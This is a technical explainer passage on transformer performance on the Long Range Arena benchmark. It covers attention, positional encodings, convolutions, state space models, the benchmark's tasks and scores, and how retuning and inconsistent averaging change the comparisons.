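# Why transformers underperform on long-range benchmarks: the Long Range Arena evidence and the locality explanation

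## Background: attention, convolution and distance in a sequence

A transformer is a neural network that uses an operation called attention to process a sequence, such as the characters of a text or the pixels of an image in reading order. Transformers dominate language modelling but do much worse on the Long Range Arena (LRA), a set of six classification tasks on sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) proposed these tasks as a common test for models of long inputs. A transformer trained on them from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the task's labels, scores far below state space models and long convolutions. A leading explanation is locality, since those two designs give nearby positions more weight than distant ones from the start and an ordinary transformer does not. Judging that explanation requires knowing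 how each design moves information along a sequence.

### Self-attention

A layer of a transformer receives a list of vectors, one for each element (or token) of the sequence. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every position. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a score for how much i should draw on j. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores for position i and divides them by their sum, which leaves positive weights that add up to one. The output at i is the average of all the values under those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and wrote the operation for all positions at once:

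softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. If these entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. Dividing by √d reduces this variance to 1. Without the division, a large d can produce very large scores, at which softmax hardly responds to changes in the weights.

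Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel (eight "heads" in the original model), then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. Attention is therefore the only part of a transformer that carries information between positions. In full attention, every position can draw on every other, so any two elements are one step apart however long the sequence is. This requires computing a score for every pair, or about 268 million scores per head for a sequence of 16,384 elements. Language models usually add a causal mask, which blocks each position from drawing on later ones.

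### Telling attention about order

The attention formula uses the contents of the vectors, not their positions. Shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them, so each word gets the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". *Self-Attention* (2018) describes the mechanism as "completely invariant to sequence ordering". A causal mask gives a little information about order, because each position then attends to a different number of vectors, but transformers need a positional encoding to supply the rest.

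Vaswani and colleagues gave each position its own vector of sines and cosines, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000·2π positions, and added it to the token's embedding. For any fixed offset k, the encoding of position p + k is a linear function of the encoding of p, which they hoped would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position. The encodings give the model information about distance, but they don't make a randomly initialised layer prefer one distance to another.

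Rotary encoding works on the queries and keys instead. It cuts each of them into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in the plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel and only their difference remains:

score(i, j) = qᵢᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ kⱼ

Here R is the rotation for a single step. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) calls rotary encoding the dominant choice in modern large language models.

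Rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance when queries and keys are constant vectors that already point the same way, but it need not do so otherwise. People often state the effect without this condition, and Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, count rotary encoding as a source of local bias. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that for random Gaussian queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at that distance. In Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, they found heads that use this to attend to the previous token. Rotary encoding is therefore better thought of as a way to make relative position available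 to attention, which training can turn into a preference for neighbours or for something else. When rotary encoding produces decay, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds the effect much smaller than that of an explicit distance penalty.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is such a penalty. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, dropped the added encodings and subtracted from each score an amount proportional to distance:

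score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d − m·|i − j|

Each attention head has its own constant slope m. In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, and training never changes them. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, subtracting m·|i − j| multiplies the weight, before normalisation, by e^(−m·|i − j|). At a distance of 20 positions, that factor is about 0.00005 in the head with the steepest slope and 0.92 in the one with the flattest. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) therefore treats ALiBi as a kind of attention window. The window has soft edges, because a strong enough match between query and key can outweigh the penalty. Press and colleagues designed ALiBi for language models that run on longer texts than they were trained on, and their version covers only past positions. The absolute value in the formula extends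 it to models that read in both directions.

ALiBi is a clear example of positional locality, a tendency to weight nearby positions more heavily than distant ones. It is also an inductive bias, a preference that a model's design gives it before training.

### Convolution and its kernel

A convolution also forms weighted sums over positions, but its weights depend only on distance:

yₙ = K₀uₙ + K₁uₙ₋₁ + K₂uₙ₋₂ + …

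The u's are the inputs, the y's are the outputs, and the list K₀, K₁, K₂, … is the kernel. (A kernel centred on n can also cover later positions.) A convolution uses the same kernel at every position and for every input, whereas attention computes new weights from the contents each time. A convolution needs no positional encoding, since each entry in the kernel already corresponds to a fixed number of steps back.

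Most convolutional networks use short kernels, of perhaps five weights. A long, or global, convolution has a kernel as long as the sequence, so learning each weight separately requires many parameters. In *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) estimated that one layer with 256 channels would need about 4 million parameters on the longest LRA task, and warned that so many can lead to overfitting. A linear recurrence can instead generate the whole kernel from a few numbers.

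### From a recurrence to a kernel

A recurrence reads the sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state x:

xₙ = Axₙ₋₁ + Buₙ
yₙ = Cxₙ

A, B and C are learned matrices. At each step the layer multiplies the old state by A, adds the new input through B, and reads the output off through C. State space models, among them the S4 model of Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, have this form once they are applied to discrete data. Starting from an empty state, the first steps are

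x₀ = Bu₀
x₁ = ABu₀ + Bu₁
x₂ = A²Bu₀ + ABu₁ + Bu₂

Every input picks up one more factor of A for each step that passes after it arrives. Multiplying by C gives the output at any position:

yₙ = CBuₙ + CABuₙ₋₁ + CA²Buₙ₋₂ + … + CAⁿBu₀

This is a convolution with kernel Kₖ = CAᵏB. Calculating the output step by step or all at once gives identical results, so a model can train with the fast parallel form and later run as a recurrence. The equivalence depends on linearity. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, so their output can't be written as a convolution with a kernel built from powers of A.

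What happens to Aᵏ as k grows depends on the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its own special directions. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, rewrite the recurrence in those directions, where A becomes a diagonal matrix with the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … along it. Each kernel weight is then a sum of terms proportional to λ₁ᵏ, λ₂ᵏ and so on. If an eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle, so that its magnitude exceeds 1, its term explodes. If all of them lie inside, every term shrinks geometrically and the kernel decays. The speed of the decay varies enormously with how close to the circle they lie:

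| Magnitude of eigenvalue | Left after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

A layer with eigenvalues of several magnitudes thus holds both short and long memories, so a bias towards nearby positions is compatible with a very long reach. The decay also doesn't have to be smooth. Complex eigenvalues make the kernel oscillate as it shrinks, and terms of opposite sign can make it rise first. For example, 0.99ᵏ − 0.9ᵏ is zero at k = 0, peaks near k = 25 and then falls.

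### How far stacked layers reach

Stacking layers also extends the reach of short kernels and short attention windows. Suppose each position can draw on r positions to either side in one layer. After the first layer, its vector carries information from up to r positions away. In the second layer, it draws on neighbours that already carry information from up to r positions further out, so the reach becomes 2r. After T layers, the reach is rT. *LT2* (2026) proves this by induction.

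Miralles-González and colleagues use convolutions with 61-weight kernels, which cover the current position and r = 30 positions on each side. Six layers extend this to 30 × 6 = 180 positions on each side, so the receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one position's output, is 361 positions wide. Two inputs as far as 360 positions apart can both influence the output at a position halfway between them. A causal window of W positions usually includes the current one, so each layer adds W − 1 positions, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) notes.

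When a 32 × 32 image is flattened row by row, vertically adjacent pixels are 32 positions apart, just outside the reach of one layer with r = 30. Six such layers reach five rows up and down. Connecting the first element of a 16,384-element sequence with the last would take 547 of these layers, but only one layer of full attention.

The product rT is an upper limit, and typical influence stays well below it. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) treats the spread of a signal through a related kind of stacked layer as a sum of independent steps, so the variances add and the typical distance grows with the square root of the depth. Six layers that each average 61 positions equally would spread a signal with a standard deviation of about 43 positions, compared with a maximum of 180. Other weights can carry the signal farther than equal averaging does, but the model has to learn them. *Block-Recurrent Transformers*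 (2022) likewise points out that windowed attention needs several "hops" in a row to use its full theoretical range, and that these are harder to learn than a single hop.

### What pooling adds

A sequence classifier has to turn thousands of output vectors into one answer. A common method is mean pooling, which averages the final layer's vectors over all positions and passes the average to a small classifier. Miralles-González and colleagues use mean pooling in both their transformers and their convolutional models.

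Average pooling lets even a strictly local network use the whole input. If the classifier is linear, its score for the average equals the average of its scores for the separate positions, so each stretch of the sequence contributes to the result separately. That may be enough to decide whether a film review is favourable, because "wonderful" near the start and "tedious" near the end can each affect the score without the network relating one to the other.

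Some questions defeat vote-counting. Suppose the label says whether the first and last symbols of a sequence are equal, each symbol is 0 or 1, everything between them is fixed, and they are too far apart to meet in any receptive field. The pooled score is then one number that depends on the first symbol plus another that depends on the last. It would have to be above the threshold for 0…0 and 1…1 and below it for 0…1 and 1…0. But the first two scores have the same sum as the last two, so no choice of numbers works. (A nonlinear classifier after the average could manage it, if the average kept a record of both symbols.)

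### What counts as a long-range dependency

A long-range dependency exists when the correct output depends jointly on elements that are far apart, so it cannot be determined by judging short stretches separately and adding up the results. A long input does not necessarily contain one, and a 4,000-byte review may have none that matters for its label.

It is hard to measure how much distance a task requires. Tay and colleagues proposed the "required attention span", the attention-weighted average distance between a position and those it attends to in a trained transformer. Despite its name, this measure describes one particular model rather than what the task requires. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that a different model might solve the same task while attending over shorter distances.

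Long-range dependencies also differ in structure. Some require matching a single distant pair, as when a door code appears in the first line of a text and must be recalled in the last. The text in between does not help, and full attention is well suited to this case because the final query can pick out the right key in one step. Other dependencies link distant elements through a hierarchy, in which local parts combine into larger ones. To evaluate MAX(2, MIN(8, 5), 3), one first reduces the inner expression to 5 and then takes the maximum of 2, 5 and 3. ListOps, one of the LRA tasks, consists of much longer expressions of this sort. In Pathfinder, another LRA task, the model must decide whether a dashed path joins two points in an image. The points may be far apart, but the path between them is a chain of short links.

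Zimerman and Wolf (2023) build on this difference in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*. They argue that the layers that do well on long sequences capture distant dependencies by combining local ones step by step, and that attention, which compares positions in pairs, has trouble doing this unless it is biased towards nearby positions. If they are right, a preference for nearby positions could help with a hierarchical long-range task, though it has no obvious use in the door code example.

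### Three ways a model can fail

Zimerman and Wolf consider three possible causes when a model scores badly. The model may lack expressiveness, meaning that no setting of its weights computes the right answer. Optimisation may fail, so that a good setting exists but training does not find it. Or the model may fail to generalise, so that its trained weights fit the training examples but do poorly on new ones.

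Accuracy on the training examples helps to tell these apart. If training accuracy is high but test accuracy is low, the problem is generalisation. If training accuracy is low, either of the other two could be the cause, and deciding between them requires further evidence, such as a proof that suitable weights exist or another training run that finds them.

Orvieto and colleagues trained a stack of linear recurrences on Path-X, the version of Pathfinder with 16,384 pixels, where guessing yields 50%. Optimisation failed at first, and both training and test accuracy stayed at chance. After they rescaled the inputs to the hidden state, training accuracy rose but test accuracy did not, so the remaining problem was generalisation. They then also started the eigenvalues close to the positive real axis, which makes the kernels oscillate slowly and favours broad patterns over fine ones. With both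 changes, the model learned the training set and eventually reached 94.2% on the test set. Expressiveness was not the obstacle in either failure, because neither change enlarged the set of functions the network could compute. The matrix B could have absorbed the rescaling, and the eigenvalue change affected only the starting point of training.

Inductive bias matters most for the second failure. Many settings of the weights may fit the same training examples, and a model's design and initial weights influence which of them training reaches. Fitting the training set is also limited evidence that a model can represent the rule behind the examples, because a large network can memorise them instead.

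## 2020: The Long Range Arena and its first scores

By 2020, researchers had published many versions of the transformer that avoid scoring every pair of positions. Most developers of these "efficient transformers" claimed to match the original's accuracy, but nearly every model was tested on its own set of tasks, so the claims were hard to compare. Tay and colleagues, at Google Research and DeepMind, built the Long Range Arena to test them all on the same tasks.

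Tay and colleagues also objected to how some of these models had reached their scores. The developers of BigBird and Linformer, for example, had pretrained their models on a large body of unlabelled text before training them on the task itself. A good result might then come from the new form of attention or from the pretraining, and the score alone doesn't show which. The Long Range Arena therefore excluded pretraining, which also kept its computing requirements low enough for groups without industrial hardware.

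"Long Range Arena" also avoids language modelling, the usual test for transformers. It argues that short-range word patterns mask whatever long-range signal ordinary text contains, and cites an earlier finding that recurrent language models with attention rarely attend more than seven words back. Question answering over long documents generally requires pretrained systems, and most common language-understanding tasks consist of single sentences. The benchmark therefore uses six classification tasks with long inputs and simple outputs.

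The ban on pretraining is reasonable for comparing designs, but people almost always pretrain the transformers they use. An LRA score therefore measures a transformer in a condition that is rare outside the benchmark.

### The six tasks

| Task | Input | Length | Question | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Nested operations on digits | Up to 2,000 symbols | What is the value, 0 to 9? | 10% |
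| Text | Film review, as bytes | Up to 4,000 | Is it favourable? | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two scientific papers, as bytes | 4,000 each | Does one cite the other? | 50% |
| Image | Grey photograph, as pixels | 1,024 | Which of ten classes is it? | 10% |
| Pathfinder | Drawing of dashed paths, as pixels | 1,024 | Does a path join the two circles? | 50% |
| Path-X | The same at higher resolution | 16,384 | Does a path join the two circles? | 50% |

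ListOps is a lengthened form of an older test of whether networks can parse nested structure. Tay and colleagues give this short example:

[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]

Each bracket opens with an operation, and the inner brackets come first:

1. [MIN 2 3] is the smaller of 2 and 3, which is 2.
2. [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2] is the middle value once the digits are in order. They become 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, so the median is 5.
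3. The outer expression is now [MAX 4 3 2 1 0 5], and the answer is 5.

Whether a digit affects the answer depends on the brackets around it. Changing the 5 in the median to a 3 would make the median 3 and the answer 4, but changing the 8 to a 7 would leave the answer the same. In the full task, an opening bracket and its closing bracket can be hundreds of symbols apart. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) reports that a padding symbol fills shorter expressions up to a length of 2,048. A uniform random guess is right 10% of the time. Always giving the most common answer does better, because MAX and MIN favour high and low digits.

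The Text task uses reviews from the film site IMDb. The model reads them byte by byte, roughly one letter at a time, and has to learn where words begin and end. Tay and colleagues note that models without pretraining score in the high 80s on the same reviews when they receive whole words, but only in the mid 60s when they receive characters. The gap of about 20 points therefore comes from having to assemble letters into words, which depends on nearby letters.

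In Retrieval, the model encodes the two papers separately, with the same weights, and compresses each into a single vector. A small network then receives both vectors, their element-by-element product and their difference, and predicts whether a citation links the papers. Because attention never spans both papers, the model cannot directly match a phrase in one with a phrase in the other, so the task tests how well it summarises 4,000 bytes.

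The Image task uses greyscale versions of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as ships and frogs. The model receives each of the 256 possible intensities as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that intensity 130 is nearly the same as 131 and very different from 10.

Pathfinder comes from vision research and draws on experiments on how people trace curves. Each drawing contains two small circles, several dashed paths and enough distracting ones to make a quick glance unreliable. Path-X enlarges the drawing from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels and keeps the task the same. Tay and colleagues included Path-X to test whether a model that can do the small version fails on the large one because the sequence is longer.

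### What flattening does to a picture

Half of the tasks are pictures that the model receives as a single row of pixels. Counting rows and columns from zero, the pixel in row r and column c of a 32 × 32 image lands at position

32r + c

When a 32 × 32 image is flattened row by row, a pixel's right-hand neighbour is one position later in the sequence, but its three neighbours in the row below are 31, 32 and 33 positions later. The last pixel of one row is next to the first pixel of the following row, although they are at opposite edges of the image. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels, the usual filter size in image networks, spans 67 positions, 58 of them outside the patch. In Path-X, vertical neighbours are 128 positions apart and the same patch spans 259.

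Distance in the sequence is therefore a poor measure of distance in the picture. A vertical line ten pixels long spans 289 positions in the sequence, even though each pixel is adjacent to the next in the picture.

Transformers on these tasks get no information about rows and columns, so they have to learn the layout from the labels, and they partly succeed. Tay and colleagues examined the position vectors that a transformer had learned on Image and found that pixels close together in the picture had more similar vectors. The pattern was clearer for vertical closeness than for horizontal.

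### The first scores

Tay and colleagues trained a standard transformer, a simple form of local attention and nine published variants. Longformer and BigBird combine a window around each position with a few positions that attend everywhere, and BigBird adds random links. The Sparse Transformer uses other fixed patterns. The Linear Transformer and Performer replace the softmax with functions that don't require a score for every pair. Linformer compresses the keys and values, Reformer and the Sinkhorn Transformer select which parts of the sequence to compare, and Synthesizer produces its weights without comparing queries and keys. The accuracies, in percent, were:

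| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Synthesizer | 36.99 | 61.68 | 54.67 | 41.61 | 69.45 | 52.88 |
| Sinkhorn Transformer | 33.67 | 61.20 | 53.83 | 41.23 | 67.45 | 51.48 |
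| Performer | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
| Linformer | 35.70 | 53.94 | 52.27 | 38.56 | 76.34 | 51.36 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.07 | 63.58 | 59.59 | 44.24 | 71.71 | 51.24 |
| Reformer | 37.27 | 56.10 | 53.40 | 38.07 | 68.50 | 50.67 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
| Local attention | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |

(The published average for the Sinkhorn Transformer is 51.39, but its five scores average 51.48.)

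Uniform guessing would average 34% over these five tasks, so the standard transformer was about 20 points better than chance. Its 57.46% on Retrieval was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. No model scored above 50% on Path-X, whether it trained on the large drawings from the start or on the small ones first. Tay and colleagues left Path-X out of the average because it did not separate the models, but kept it in the benchmark as a challenge. Other designs succeeded on it from 2021 onwards.

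In 2020 the table was mainly useful for comparing the speed and memory use of transformer variants. On reviews of 4,000 bytes, Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the standard transformer, and Linformer needed 0.99 GB of memory per device where the standard transformer needed 9.48 GB. Most variants scored only a few points lower than the standard transformer. Because the table contains only transformers, it does not show whether all of them were doing badly.

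The ranking among the models is also fragile. BigBird came first without winning a single task. ListOps accounts for much of the order, since four models scored between 15% and 19% on it and the rest scored above 33%. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the ranking on subsets of the tasks. The Sparse Transformer comes first when ListOps is left out, and the standard transformer comes first when Pathfinder is left out. BigBird's 0.62-point lead over full attention is therefore no evidence that its attention pattern is better.

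Local attention's last place shows that isolated blocks work badly. It does not show that short windows fail in general, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that these tasks need distant information. Tay and colleagues cut the sequence into blocks that do not overlap, and each position could attend only within its own block. Stacking layers extends the reach of a sliding window, but it cannot carry information between separate blocks. On ListOps, Text and Retrieval, the models also classified from the final vector of one special token rather than from an average over all positions. With separate blocks, that vector can depend only on the block containing the token, unless the token has some wider access that the description does not mention. A model is unlikely to evaluate a ListOps expression correctly from one block. Longformer, whose windows overlap, came within a point of full attention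 on average.

### Image: a large gap between training and test

Image is the one task for which Tay and colleagues also published training accuracies, and they change how the test scores look:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69.45 | 42.44 |
| Local attention | 63.19 | 41.46 |
| BigBird | 71.49 | 40.83 |
| Performer | 73.90 | 42.77 |
| Linformer | 97.23 | 38.56 |
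| Synthesizer | 97.31 | 41.61 |

The standard transformer's accuracy was 27 points lower on new pictures than on the ones it had trained on. Linformer and Synthesizer learned the training pictures almost perfectly but got about six in ten test pictures wrong, so they plainly failed to generalise. The transformer's case is more mixed, because it also misclassified 30% of its training pictures. Tay and colleagues tried various forms of regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) on every model but could not close the gap.

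A wide residual network, a convolutional design for images, reaches 89.21% on the same grey photographs without an artificially enlarged training set, so the pictures themselves are not the obstacle. Tay and colleagues also tried two changes to the transformer that the benchmark's rules forbid. Giving attention the relative positions of pixels in two dimensions raised the transformer's test accuracy from 42.44% to 61.72%. Replacing the first step, which turns each pixel into a vector, with a small convolution over 3 × 3 patches raised it to 75.32%.

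These two figures, which appear in an appendix, are the earliest support within the benchmark for the locality explanation. Adding a single early layer that combines neighbouring pixels raised the score by 33 points, with the attention layers still in place above it. But the convolution also treats pixel intensities as numbers, whereas the original model treats them as unrelated symbols, so some of the gain may come from that change. The result with relative positions avoids this problem because it concerns only where pixels are. It suggests that flattening the images lowered the score by about 19 points, though it doesn't show whether the model lacked a preference for nearby pixels or lacked information about which pixels were nearby.

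### Required attention span

To support the claim that their tasks are long-range, Tay and colleagues used the required attention span, the weighted average distance over which a trained transformer attends. If aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, the span at i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |i − j|

"Long Range Arena" took the best standard transformer for each task and averaged this quantity over all its attention modules and 1,000 random validation examples. The average was high for every task, so the paper concluded that a transformer has to do more than combine local information.

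The Long Range Arena paper says in a footnote that the measure mainly indicates how the tasks differ, based on "a reasonably strong model", and that a better model might attend over shorter ranges.

The way the span is calculated gives further reason for caution. A position that gives 90% of its attention to its immediate neighbour and 10% to something 1,000 positions away has a span of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 101. A layer that has learned nothing and spreads its attention evenly would have a span of about 341 on a 1,024-pixel image, because the average distance between two random positions in a sequence of length N is about N/3. A large span could therefore mean that the task needs distant information or that the transformer has failed to find the useful nearby positions. Given the accuracies in the table, the second explanation is plausible.

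### One setting for every model

Tay and colleagues presented their scores as provisional. They thought a perfectly fair comparison was close to impossible because the models' settings could be combined in so many ways. For each task, they used the same number of layers, number of heads and vector size in every model. They warned that aggressive tuning might change both the best scores and the ranking of the models, and invited other groups to submit better results.

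Some of the settings look modest. The ListOps and Retrieval models trained for 5,000 steps. The Retrieval models had four layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and trained on 32 pairs of papers per step. For Image, "Long Range Arena" searched widely but chose the values with the best average over all the variants, which may not be the best values for the standard transformer. For Text, it trained each model on reviews cut to 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 bytes and reported the best of the four results, so a model's score on the "4,000-byte" task may come from reading only the first 1,000 bytes of each review.

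*Flexformer* (2026), which proposes a faster form of attention, reports a five-task average of 56.55 for a rerun of the standard transformer, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The original average was 54.39. Nearly all of the improvement comes from three tasks, and Retrieval alone rises by 7 points to 64.49. Image stays about the same, at 41.89. From 2021 onwards, other groups had obtained considerably higher transformer scores by retuning.

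### The 2020 scores in later papers

Tay and colleagues told researchers with a new model that they could reprint the benchmark's results table unchanged, provided they kept the model size, did no pretraining and did not alter the tasks, for instance by supplying words instead of characters or adding spatial information to Image. Researchers therefore didn't have to train the eleven baselines themselves. It also meant that the transformer's scores from a first attempt with shared settings could remain the standard baseline for years.

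In *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared their new model, Converter, with a "vanilla" transformer scoring 36.37, 64.27, 57.46, 42.44 and 71.40, exactly the scores the Long Range Arena paper reported for the transformer in 2020. Converter averaged 75.94, an apparent gain of 21.55 points over the transformer.

Much of that gain has little to do with Converter's replacement for attention. Zhang and colleagues chose Converter's settings by cross-validation, while the transformer used the common settings of 2020. Converter also gets information about order from a two-layer recurrent network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that network with the original transformer's sine and cosine encodings, the average of Converter's five scores fell to 63.11, which removes more than half of the gain.

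A newer model's lead over the transformer's 2020 scores reflects both its design and five or more years of better training practice. Only training both models with similar care can isolate the effect of the design.

### Averages with and without Path-X

Papers also calculate the average LRA score differently. Tay and colleagues averaged five tasks and left out Path-X. Once some models could solve Path-X, other researchers wanted to include it and needed a score for the models that failed. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a survey of state space models by Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), traces the conventions. The papers introducing S4 and several of its successors average six tasks and score a failure on Path-X as 50, the result expected from random guessing. The paper introducing DSS, a simplified relative of S4, scores its own failed runs as 0 but copies a transformer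 average that counted the failure as 50, so its table mixes two rules.

The same task scores then produce different averages:

| Model | Five tasks | Six tasks, failure counted as 50 | Six tasks, failure counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2020) | 54.39 | 53.66 | 45.32 |
| Local attention (2020) | 46.06 | 46.71 | 38.38 |
| S4 | 84.03 | 86.09 | 86.09 |

The middle convention counts a failure on Path-X as 50%. This slightly lowers the transformer's average, which is above 50% on the other tasks, and slightly raises local attention's, which is below 50%. Including Path-X raises S4's average by two points, because it is S4's best task, at 96.35%.

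The often-quoted 86.09 for S4 is an average over six tasks. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) leaves out Path-X and reports an average of 84.0 for the same model. Somvanshi and colleagues write that 86.09 comes from later, improved training settings, and that the S4 paper originally reported 80.48.

S4's average score is 29.64 points higher than the 2020 transformer's over five tasks and 32.43 points higher over six. A reader moving between papers might easily compare S4's six-task average of 86.09 with the transformer's five-task average of 54.39, which gives a mismatched gap of 31.70 points. The error is small relative to the gap, but it is larger than many of the differences by which later papers rank their models.

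## 2021 onwards: Short attention windows against wider attention

Local attention came last in the 2020 scores, about eight points behind the standard transformer. In 2021 two groups retrained local attention models with better settings, and most of that gap disappeared.

In *Luna*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2021) proposed a variant that condenses the sequence into at most 256 vectors and attends to those. They also retrained the standard transformer for comparison. They closely followed the settings of Tay and colleagues except on Retrieval, where they found that 5,000 steps were too few for the models to converge. With 20,000 steps, the transformer's accuracy on Retrieval rose from 57.46% to 79.14%. Its average over the other four tasks rose by only 0.65 points, so the longer training on Retrieval explains nearly all of the increase in its five-task average, from 54.39% to 59.24%.

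Ma and colleagues list new transformer scores beside the local-attention scores from 2020, without retraining local attention, and Zimerman and Wolf reprint both rows. The 13-point difference reflects unequal training as well as a different attention pattern.

Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021) retrained local attention and six other efficient variants in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*. They tested local attention as a sliding window, where each token attends to the same number of tokens on either side, and in a blockwise version, where each token attends to its own block and half of each neighbouring block. The other six variants were Reformer, the Sinkhorn Transformer, Linformer, Performer, Nyström attention (which reconstructs the full table of attention weights from a sample) and Long-Short attention (which adds a compressed summary of the sequence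 to a local window).

Xiong and colleagues used ListOps, Text and Retrieval, the three LRA tasks without images. Every model had two layers and trained until it converged. All but Linformer, Nyström attention and Performer also had a global token, which attends to every position and which every position can attend to. The eight averages lay between 59.3 and 61.7, with the sliding window at 61.6 and the blockwise version at 61.4. The table compares some of these scores with earlier ones:

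| Model and training | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Three-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 52.70 |
| Transformer, Ma and colleagues | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 60.49 |
| Local attention, 2020 | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 40.73 |
| Sliding window, Xiong and colleagues | 37.4 | 65.7 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| Performer, 2020 | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 45.74 |
| Performer, Xiong and colleagues | 37.1 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 61.0 |

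Local attention gained 21 points, and the causes seem to differ by task. On Retrieval, the main cause is probably longer training, since full attention improved by a similar amount when Ma and colleagues quadrupled the number of steps. On ListOps, Performer's score also doubled, even though it can draw on the whole sequence and had no global token in either study. A model can therefore score below 20% on ListOps without having a short attention window, and better settings probably account for part of local attention's recovery.

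The design of the local model may have mattered most on Text, where local attention gained 13 points while the transformer and Performer hardly improved. The new versions of local attention replace the isolated blocks of 2020 with overlapping windows and a global token that collects information from the whole sequence. But Linformer also gained eight points on Text without a global token, so tuning may have helped here as well. Xiong and colleagues changed the model size, training time and attention pattern together, so the gain can't be divided exactly among them.

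### The same models after pretraining

Xiong and colleagues doubted that the LRA, which bans pretraining, predicts how well a model does in ordinary use. They therefore built each variant at the size of RoBERTa-large, a widely used language model, and pretrained it from scratch to fill in hidden tokens in books, news, stories and Wikipedia. Each model received 100,000 updates, each on 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 105 billion tokens. The models used roughly equal memory, around 16 GB per sequence, and both local models let a token attend to about 256 others.

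The models then trained on three tasks with long documents. In TriviaQA, the model finds the words in a document that answer a question. It is scored on the percentage of exact matches and on F1, which gives credit for partial overlap. In document retrieval, the model ranks documents by whether they contain the answer to a question, and it is scored on how high it ranks the right one. In Hyperpartisan, the model judges whether a news article is extremely one-sided. The first column below gives perplexity, which measures pretraining. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

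| Attention | Perplexity | TriviaQA (exact / F1) | Retrieval of documents | Hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise local | 3.39 | 68.1 / 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Sliding window | 3.47 | 65.6 / 70.7 | 83.2 | 95.3 |
| Long-Short | 3.36 | 66.5 / 71.4 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Reformer | 3.63 | 62.9 / 67.5 | 83.6 | 92.2 |
| Sinkhorn | 4.03 | 63.3 / 68.5 | 80.9 | 95.0 |
| Nyström | 3.79 | 51.5 / 57.3 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
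| Linformer | 4.14 | 59.8 / 65.2 | 80.3 | 88.7 |
| Performer | 5.58 | 24.5 / 31.9 | 66.8 | 94.9 |

Differences that were tiny on the LRA became large. Performer had beaten Linformer on the LRA average, but its F1 on TriviaQA was less than half of Linformer's. Long-Short attention, the only variant with lower perplexity than blockwise attention, also contains a local window. Giving the models equal training time instead of equal updates didn't help the faster ones. Blockwise attention reached a training perplexity of 4.04, against 4.31 for Linformer and 6.36 for Performer. The smaller differences deserve less weight, because the scores are the best results on the development data from a search over settings.

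### Overlap, block size and global tokens

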